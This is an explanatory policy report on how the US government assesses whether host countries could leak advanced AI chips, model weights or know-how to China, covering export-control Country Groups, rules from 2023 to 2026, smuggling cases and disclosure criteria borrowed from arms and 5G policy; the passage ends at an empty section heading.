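# How governments judge whether a partner country would leak advanced AI to a rival power

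## What a host country holds, and how it could reach a rival

Leading AI models run on specialised processors, most of which are designed by a handful of American companies, above all Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these advanced AI chips to China. But a chip sold to a friendly country can be shipped on to China, or a Chinese customer can use it over the internet, so the US government also has to decide which other countries may host large numbers of these chips. It often does this through export licences, which are government permissions to ship particular goods to a particular end user, meaning the organisation that finally uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences.

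Leakage means any way a rival power, in most current cases China, gains the technology or its use through the host country. Some hosts raise little doubt. The hard cases are governments that have the land, money and electricity American companies want, but are authoritarian or have security ties with China or Russia. To judge one of them, officials first need to know what it would host and how that could reach the rival. They can then assess who could compel the operator to hand over the technology, what ties the country has to the rival, how well it has enforced controls so far, whether its alignment will last, and what leverage would remain after approval.

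### Why build abroad at all

Keeping every chip at home would remove the risk of a host country leaking them, but it would cost money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates what companies gain by choosing one country over another. It models a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, comparing twelve years of revenue with the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and tax. Of the things a government can influence, time mattered most. A year's delay costs a US site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion life-cycle value, whereas a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. A full data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month, while cheap land and labour save little, because chips and other computing equipment make up around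 80 percent of the capital cost and sell for much the same price everywhere.

The estimated time from project approval to the first running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In the baseline estimate, the Emirati site is worth the most of the ten compared, but only 3.5 percent more than the American one. That baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance added, the Emirati site is worth 1.7 percent less than the American one.

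A margin that thin would not justify much risk. The better argument for building abroad is that American sites may get slower. One extra year would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and grid queues and local opposition both make delays more likely. Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds bring capital. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training, so their model's numbers apply better to a site that serves customers than to a giant training cluster.

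### What stands in the building

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as valuable assets. Customers' data and the staff's knowledge belong on the list too.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the crown jewels of an AI company because a thief could use them almost without restraint. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer publishes its weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up less than three terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

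What a thief could take from a site depends on the work done there. A training site holds the code and data for making a new model, as well as the half-finished weights, possibly months before any public release. A research site may hold no finished product, but its experiments show which ideas worked and which failed, and that knowledge could save a competitor a great deal of money. A site that only answers users' queries (inference) reveals much less about how the developer built the model, but it still has to hold a working copy of the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) therefore sets out a design for such sites meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

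For now, data centers abroad are also more likely to be used for inference than for training. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, estimates that American developers have committed most of their training computing through 2027 to long-term contracts with companies such as Microsoft and Google, which leaves only marginal training runs to place elsewhere. So what many hosts hold depends mainly on which models a developer agrees to run there and how new those models are.

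### Diversion of chips

Diversion is the leakage of hardware, in which chips sold to one buyer or country end up with another. It requires no decision by the host government. A trading company orders servers, names itself or a client as the end user, and ships them to someone else. The government may contribute only through weak customs checks or a lack of interest in looking for diversion.

The way chips reach the market makes this easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many small, scattered resellers. After a resale, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, though they may not ignore red flags to avoid knowing. The foreign reseller remains liable under US law, but proving the case can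 require company records and inspections abroad, which are hard to get without the host government's cooperation. A host government can therefore do a lot of damage by responding slowly to such requests, even if it has never smuggled anything itself.

Diversion leaves records, but investigators tend to examine them late. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026 the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, was arrested over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took a similar path under false end-user paperwork. In both cases, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Export controls assume that someone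 can detect diversion through third countries, but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, they do not provide the means to do so.

Outsiders can see little of the smuggling, so their estimates of the total are rough. According to Epoch AI, analysts in late 2023 still thought the volume was fairly low. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, in a working paper announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

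Even a visit may not establish where the chips are. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department added a Chinese national, Shuwei Sam Shao, to a case against people linked to the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group sent servers to China, some of them to customers with military ties, and then showed replicas to US inspectors, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that the replicas carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The allegations await trial, but they suggest that an inspector should check whether a server works.

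The risk of smuggling or theft also depends on the type of hardware. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

### Remote access

A customer in the rival country can use the chips through remote access, renting time on them over a network. The chips never move, so an inspector who counted every serial number would find none missing. The data centre's operator can see who pays, although a front company may hide the real customer. The operator often knows little about what the customer is computing.

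For years a host government had no particular reason to stop this trade, because US rules dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies access in this way. Prosecutors also allege in the December indictment that Shao's companies concealed server orders meant for Megaspeed and for customers in China, so one intermediary can apparently serve both routes.

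In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for chips that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs one. BIS also warned that host countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

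The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running chips equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. A customer could reach the threshold with about 0.3 percent of a site that size, and would be easy to overlook among legitimate customers.

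Analysts disagree about how much harm remote access does. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, wanted to stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely and from using the chips for military or intelligence work. They opposed a complete ban, partly because Chinese companies that rent foreign computing stay dependent on it. This argument has some merit, since an operator can cut off a tenant overnight but can't recall a smuggled server. However, cutting off a tenant doesn't recover the models it has already trained and transferred home.

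### Weights taken by theft or by law

A foreign intelligence service could break into the data centre's network or recruit someone who works there. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks to model weights and describes state-backed operatives who get remote technical jobs under stolen identities. The host government might help the thieves or might be poor at catching spies. In late 2024, semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that theft would be "a lot easier" at a site abroad, in part because US agencies are less able to investigate and prevent it there.

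The host can also obtain the weights lawfully. Many governments can order a company on their territory to disclose data or change how it operates, and Brookings includes close allies among them. Such an order gives the host a copy of the weights, which then leaks to the rival if the host shares it or if the rival has penetrated the agency that holds it.

Either event could stay secret for a long time, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. Many smuggling cases are public partly because physical shipments require invoices.

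US export law covers this route unevenly. The November 2026 rule removed the control category that an earlier regulation had created for model weights. The Commerce Department can still act by individual order, and in June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

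### Models trained in the host country

A host with enough chips of its own could supply a rival with AI models without stealing them. Pilz pointed out that Gulf states could "even just train AI models and send them to China". Unlike smuggling, this requires a deliberate choice by the government or a company close to it, so the risk depends almost entirely on political alignment, and good customs enforcement would not reduce it. Such a transfer would also be very hard to detect, because both parties are willing and no American company has lost anything it could report.

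The number of chips and skilled researchers in a host country limits what it could leak. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that tens of thousands of advanced chips over two to three years posed a manageable risk to America's lead, while more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track for frontier-scale data centres. They added that many of these countries lack the researchers to train a competitive model, however many chips they have. The exact thresholds are now dated because clusters have grown, but it remains true that a host with too few chips has no model that a rival with its own AI industry would want.

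### Know-how carried by people

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design knowledge behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to attack them and stresses that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak an insight. Cyber defences alone cannot stop such leaks. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of a valuable method.

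A host government can encourage this route without hostile intent. It can require foreign cloud companies to take local partners and train local engineers, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues count among the ordinary benefits of hosting data centres. This would probably not be seen as leakage until one of those engineers moved to a laboratory in the rival country, and by then there may be nothing to trace.

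Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favoured joint ventures for large Gulf projects, since US officials would have an American company to hold responsible for diversion. But these ventures also put local staff beside American engineers every day, where they can learn skills that could reach a rival. That risk is probably worth taking at a site used only to answer queries, because there is less to learn there. It looks harder to justify where the partners train new models together.

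### War, dependence and repression

Other dangers of hosting abroad often come up in the same debates but don't involve a rival obtaining anything. One is war damage. Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Another is domestic repression. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that Gulf governments want AI for surveillance and social control, and a host could use its chips that way without leaking any to a rival. An American operator with strict access rules makes theft harder, but such measures against leakage do little to prevent drone strikes or repression.

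Dependence on the host is a separate problem from leakage, but it can make leaks harder to punish. Data centres are expensive to move, so a country that hosts a large share of America's computing could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* envisages a relationship in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly while the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to refuse future licences the strongest American tool against a host that leaks, because chips need replacing every three to five years. Washington will find that threat harder to carry out if American companies' models run in the data centres that would be denied new chips.

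## How US export law sorts countries

US export rules sort countries into lists called Country Groups. These lists are consulted before anyone at BIS judges a host government, and they largely decide whether a shipment of chips needs a licence. An exporter who needs no licence doesn't apply for one, so officials have no application to study. A data centre in a country where no licence is needed can receive tens of thousands of chips without anyone in Washington asking who owns it or who rents its servers.

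### The groups that matter for chips

Countries in the A groups cooperate with the United States on export control, while those in the D groups raise a particular concern. A country can be in both.

A:5, the most favoured list, covers most of NATO, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and, since 2018, India. Exporters can send these countries many military and dual-use goods under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization, as long as they keep records and meet its conditions. A:6 is a short list of partners, including Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, that get a narrower version of the same permission.

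D:1 lists countries of national security concern, including China, Russia and several other former Soviet states. D:4 concerns missile technology and has long included much of the Middle East. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, so an exporter could not, for example, use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade fair, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also countries with hardly any data centres, such as Somalia. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. They treat Hong Kong as part of China.

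BIS drew up none of these lists with AI chips in mind. Since 19 November 2026 they have had roughly these effects on chip exports:

| Group | What the list is for | Effect on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Closest export-control partners | No licence needed because of the destination, except in the UAE |
| A:6 | Partners with narrower privileges | The same, except in Singapore |
| D:1 | National security concerns | Licence needed, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 |
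| D:4 | Missile proliferation | Licence needed, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 |
| D:5 | US arms embargoes | Licence needed and normally refused, apart from some sales to China; the restriction follows companies abroad |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Named one by one for diversion risk | Licence needed, except for companies with a US parent |

A country can be in more than one group. Israel, for example, is in Country Group D:4 because of concerns about missile technology, but it is also in A:6, so an ordinary Israeli buyer needs no licence.

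### October 2023: beyond China

The first chip controls, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries: those in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS had no list of countries likely to leak chips, so it used these existing groups. Saudi Arabia and the UAE came under the new requirement because they were in D:4, the missile technology group. Malaysia was in none of the three D groups, so a Malaysian company could still buy the chips without a licence.

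BIS reviewed licence applications for D:1 and D:4 countries with a presumption of approval, and those for D:5 countries with a presumption of denial, which the applicant had to overcome.

The 2023 rule also required a licence for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the firm at the top of the ownership chain) was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was buying. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have ordered through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. The requirement has proved more durable than anything BIS has tried since.

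### January 2025: three tiers

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement depending on the country. According to the trade-law bulletin *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, places that accepted certain security measures would get access to the best American models and to the large clusters of chips needed to train them.

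The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen partners: ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an environment in which companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only the first criterion concerned leakage. BIS published no scores for individual countries, so a government left out of the top tier could not tell which criterion it had failed.

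The bottom tier was D:5 plus Macau. Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, went into the middle and faced a ceiling. Through 2027, each country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. OpenAI's Abilene site alone had about five times as many H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. There were several ways round the ceiling:

- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's quota.
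- A government that signed a technology agreement with Washington could double its country's quota.
- A company that passed a security review could build up to roughly 320,000 H100s in one middle-tier country by the end of 2027.
- Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

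The ceiling had some merit as a way to handle uncertainty about a host. It limited how much a government could leak, so officials didn't have to predict whether it would. It also kept most countries from hosting the largest training clusters unless they accepted American conditions. But it gave Poland, a NATO member with American troops on its soil, the same quota as Pakistan.

Countries in the middle tier objected strongly. Seventeen of the EU's twenty-seven members were in it, and the European Commission said the Union should be able to buy American chips without limits. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely between countries such as Germany and Poland. Switzerland protested too. India was placed in the middle tier even though it had been in A:5 for more than six years, so two lists kept by the same agency now implied different levels of trust in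 it.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and had insulted dozens of friendly governments by giving them second-class status. President Trump was in Riyadh that day, at the start of a Gulf tour that produced several large chip deals. The tiers never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well they would have prevented leakage.

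### May 2026: what BIS still enforced

The announcement left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations, which caused a problem nobody seems to have planned for. The rule had folded the 2023 ownership test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. If BIS was no longer enforcing that requirement, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy those chips freely.

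The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to answer in writing. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, explains that the ownership test predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied in every country outside the United States, so exporters should have been seeking licences for such sales all along. However, the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Chips that such subsidiaries bought during that year could therefore stay where they were, at least "until further notice".

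By July 2026 the rules BIS was enforcing were close to those of October 2023. The chip licence requirement covered countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and companies anywhere with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A Federal Register notice that month moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 but still required a licence for chip sales to Emirati buyers that BIS had not approved.

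### November 2026: renting and named countries

Neither the lists nor the ownership test covered a Chinese company that rented chips from somebody else. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The position made sense when export control dealt mainly with machines and software, but it allowed data centres to rent Chinese companies chips that nobody could legally sell them.

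The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that supply such customers above the threshold described earlier. Morrison Foerster point out that an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

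The rules also exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show a user, so a Chinese company can still rent as much computing as it likes to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat. Even if that is true, they run on the same chips as other software, so a host government or operator willing to ignore misuse could use the exemption to hide a good deal of it.

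The second change matters more for sorting countries. BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It named them individually and left them in their existing Country Groups, so Singapore stays in A:6 but exports to it now need a licence. This was the first list BIS had made based on the risk of leakage, after three years of using lists drawn up for missile control and arms embargoes. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to it after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

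Even in these five countries, the licence requirement depends on the company as well as the country. Companies with an American parent can still bring in chips without a licence, provided the exporter reports the shipment. If an American cloud provider and a Malaysian one were building next door to each other in Johor, only the Malaysian one would need a licence. BIS evidently expects American operators to keep chips from leaking in countries where it would not trust local companies to do so.

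Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show that their foreign-made chips fall outside the controls. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of an older provision covering chips made abroad with American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the official aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. It also describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a rule that BIS issues and enforces. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around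 Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Wiley's lawyers describe the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

The text may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the text's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals open to dispute. Those deals would have relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and a company that followed that advice has a fair argument that it broke no rule.

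### If China can buy the chips itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relaxed its rules for China even as it was tightening them for third countries. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS now considers sales of these chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests the chips before they leave. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must list those linked to countries such as Russia and Iran.

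These easier terms apply only inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still presumes denial, but if the same company wants them for Shenzhen, BIS considers the application on its merits. This is hard to defend as a way to prevent leakage, because Washington has far more means of stopping misuse at a data centre in Malaysia than at one in China.

The US licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is about six times the median estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2024. All four Chinese companies highlighted by the House committee are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales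 To China In Six Months* (2026).

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped", and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China or Hong Kong. Sales then picked up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, but also that Nvidia has stopped shipping and has no plans to resume. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong waiting for its permission. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion would buy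 only 240,000 chips even at $10,000 each, which is well below the usual price.

BIS has not announced any withdrawal of the January policy, so for now a large Chinese company can obtain an American licence for H200s. But Nvidia may not ship them, or the Chinese government may block their import.

Newer chips are the main thing a host country can still leak. Nvidia's Blackwell generation exceeds the January limits, so BIS still presumes denial for exports to China, and a data centre in the Gulf or Malaysia may have tens of thousands of these chips. A Chinese buyer that could not pass the licence review, such as a military laboratory, still has a reason to smuggle even the older H200s. Beijing's import limits also make renting chips abroad more attractive, since a chip in Johor never passes through Chinese customs. The risk of leaking model weights or know-how is unchanged, because a company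 can't get these by buying an H200. If H200 sales to China resumed on a large scale, losing an H200 from a third country would do much less damage than losing a Blackwell chip, so officials should then worry mainly about hosts that receive the newest hardware.

### Cambodia and the arms embargo list

A country can change category without becoming more or less likely to leak. In December 2021 the United States put Cambodia under an arms embargo, and BIS added it to D:5. The stated reasons were corruption, human rights abuses and the growing influence of the Chinese military, which was then helping to rebuild the naval base at Ream. Military ties like this should concern anyone deciding where to put advanced chips.

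In the autumn of 2025 Cambodia signed a peace declaration with Thailand in President Trump's presence, along with a trade agreement with the United States. The State Department then lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia, citing the country's pursuit of peace and renewed defence cooperation with Washington. BIS also removed Cambodia from D:5, which follows the State Department's embargo list. Cambodia and China had opened a joint logistics and training centre at Ream only months earlier, in April 2025.

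The US may have had good diplomatic reasons for removing Cambodia from D:5, including the hope of drawing it away from China. But the removal also loosened chip controls, and nobody had to show that Cambodia had become better at stopping diversion. The restriction on companies based in a D:5 country applies wherever they operate, so the removal freed Cambodian-owned firms abroad from a test meant mostly for Chinese ones.

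### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States had sorted countries into tiers for computer exports before. From January 1996 the Clinton administration used four tiers, with limits on the speed of a single computer, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Countries in the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy computers of any speed. The second tier, which included most of Latin America and Southeast Asia, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and most of the Middle East, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

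The different limits for civilian and military buyers left sellers to work out which kind of buyer they were dealing with. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four machines without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The tier allowed civilian sales at that speed, and the company said it had understood that the machines were for environmental research. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping faster machines to the third tier, and requiring officials to check on the machines afterwards.

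The limits also became outdated. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold for the third tier to 190,000 MTOPS, because ordinary computers kept getting faster and buyers could wire many of them together. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided part of this problem by counting the total computing power in a country, so buyers gained nothing by splitting a purchase into smaller machines, though a fixed quota would still have become outdated.

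Some countries' placements have changed since 1996 in ways that an official reading that year's list would not have foreseen. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE then shared a tier with China, and Malaysia was in a more trusted one. Thirty years later, India and the UAE are in A:5, and Malaysia is on the list of diversion risks. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but then grew much closer to Washington. Malaysia became a hub for data centres and, prosecutors allege, a route for smuggled servers.

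### What officials cannot learn from a category

A Country Group records a past decision about a whole country, often made for reasons unrelated to computing. An official can learn from a D:4 listing that Washington worried about missiles in that country, but not how carefully its customs officers inspect server shipments or whether its courts would punish a company that sent the servers on to China. Membership in A:5 is no better guide, because it may reflect years of good enforcement or may be partly a reward for military cooperation and investment, both of which BIS cited when it promoted the UAE.

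The ownership test applies to the company instead of the country, but companies can get around it too. It depends on where the headquarters and ultimate parent are, and Megaspeed, which is suspected of renting chips to Chinese companies, had a Singapore address. Under the November rule, data centres and exporters are supposed to look for indirect Chinese ownership or control. But if the real owner hides behind nominees, they may need company records that only the host government can obtain, and a country's Country Group doesn't show whether its government would hand them over.

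## The written criteria for judging a partner government

Governments were judging whether partners could keep secrets long before they exported AI chips. The United States has a procedure for sharing classified military information, European governments have tests for arms exports and foreign telecoms suppliers, and China grades the countries that buy its sensitive goods. None of these was written for data centres, but they are the nearest thing to an official method because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published little about how it judges a host government.

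### Capability and intent

The US National Disclosure Policy sets out when a foreign government may receive classified military information, such as weapon designs. The policy document is itself secret, but a Pentagon official gave an unusually full account of it at a conference in Canberra in June 2001. His fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States National Disclosure Policy* (2001), lists five conditions, and a disclosure has to meet all of them:

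- It fits US foreign policy towards the recipient, which should have compatible military and political aims.
- It poses no unreasonable risk to America's own military position.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
- The recipient gets only what the purpose requires.

To decide whether a government would protect a secret, officials look for both capability and intent. They judge capability by sending a team to survey the country's security arrangements. They judge intent by negotiating an agreement under which the recipient reports any leaks, admits American security experts and accepts rules on passing information to third countries. The survey is the better evidence, since a government that meant to share a secret with China could still sign the agreement. But surveys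 take people and money, which agencies must find within their own limited budgets. *Better Information Needed to Support Decisions Affecting Proposed Weapons Transfers* (2003), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the process for deciding what to release was complex and short of information.

The United States applies a similar test to intelligence. *ICPG 403.1*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires officials to be confident that the recipient will not pass the material on without approval. They can draw on a counterintelligence assessment, the local US embassy's view or the Pentagon's security survey.

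Requiring a host country to protect model weights "about as well as the United States" would set the standard too low. American data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, so a host could match their security and still lose the weights to China.

Other parts of the disclosure policy apply better to AI. The policy divides military information into eight categories and sets the highest classification level each country may receive in each one. In the fact sheet's sample chart, "Country A" can receive top secret intelligence but only confidential information, the lowest level, about how weapons are made. Washington could treat AI the same way, clearing a country to host a site that answers users' queries but not one that trains new models.

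The policy also allows for sharing with countries that are not allies. If a request fails one of the five conditions or exceeds the country's ceiling, an interagency committee can grant an exception by unanimous agreement. If the members disagree, the chairman proposes a decision, which any member can appeal to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) reports that agencies occasionally request exceptions and get them.

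The directive that put the policy into effect, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), requires the right authority to approve a release before officials promise it to a foreign government or imply that it will happen. Large AI deals have tended to be announced before they are approved. President Trump announced the Gulf data centre agreements in May 2025, before BIS had licensed the chips for them. Refusing a licence after such an announcement would embarrass both governments, so reviewers are under pressure to find a way to approve it.

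### Diversion and re-export

Classified information mostly passes directly between governments, whereas companies buy chips and traders resell them. Arms export law is a closer match for that. The EU's Common Position on arms exports, which dates from 2008, contains eight criteria that member states apply to licence applications. Criterion Seven covers the risk that someone in the buyer country will divert the equipment or re-export it to an unwanted destination. Officials have to consider:

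- the country's legitimate defence and security needs;
- its technical ability to use the equipment;
- its ability to apply effective export controls;
- the risk of re-export, and the country's record of respecting earlier re-export conditions;
- the risk that terrorists will get the equipment;
- the risk of reverse engineering or other unintended transfer of technology.

Technical ability is easy to check and works well as a test for chips. If a country orders far more chips than it has the power and engineers to use, some of the buyers may be acting for someone else. The re-export record is harder to use because most countries have bought advanced AI chips for only a few years. An official would probably have to look at how the country has handled other controlled goods.

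The criterion applies to more than weapons. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, requires national authorities to take the Common Position into account. Britain kept almost the same list of factors when it rewrote its export licensing criteria in 2021, after leaving the EU, and it also applies them to dual-use goods. Both texts mention undesirable uses as well as undesirable users, so they could cover a chip that a Chinese customer rents without it ever leaving the building.

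Criterion Seven's weakness is that it sets no threshold for refusing a licence. Criterion Two requires a government to refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression, but Criterion Seven only requires it to consider the risk of diversion. Two member states can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same evidence without either breaking the rule.

### Pressure on the company

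When EU governments were deciding in 2019 whether Huawei and other Chinese companies could supply their 5G networks, they had to consider whether a government might force a company to hand something over. Neither the American disclosure policy nor Criterion Seven deals with this directly. The EU governments' joint risk assessment, published that October, lists circumstances that make foreign interference with a supplier more likely. One is a strong link between the supplier and a foreign government. Another is that country's law, especially where there are no legislative or democratic checks and balances, or no security or data protection agreement with the EU. The assessment also covers the supplier's ownership and any other way the government could apply pressure, including through the place where the supplier makes its equipment.

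Here Europe was the host and the concern was a foreign supplier, but the same points apply to a Malaysian or Emirati company that runs American chips. An official would need to assess them twice, once for the host government and once for China, because a Chinese shareholder or a large business in China would give Beijing leverage of its own over the company.

These criteria were not binding at first. In January 2020 the EU recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of their networks. By June 2023, when the European Commission publicly named Huawei and ZTE as riskier than other suppliers, only ten of the twenty-seven governments had used powers to restrict high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let the EU designate countries of concern and require mobile operators to remove key components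 from listed suppliers within three years. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law. The EU agreed on the criteria within a few months, but getting governments to act on them has taken seven years so far, probably because replacing Huawei equipment is expensive and annoys China.

### China's own screening

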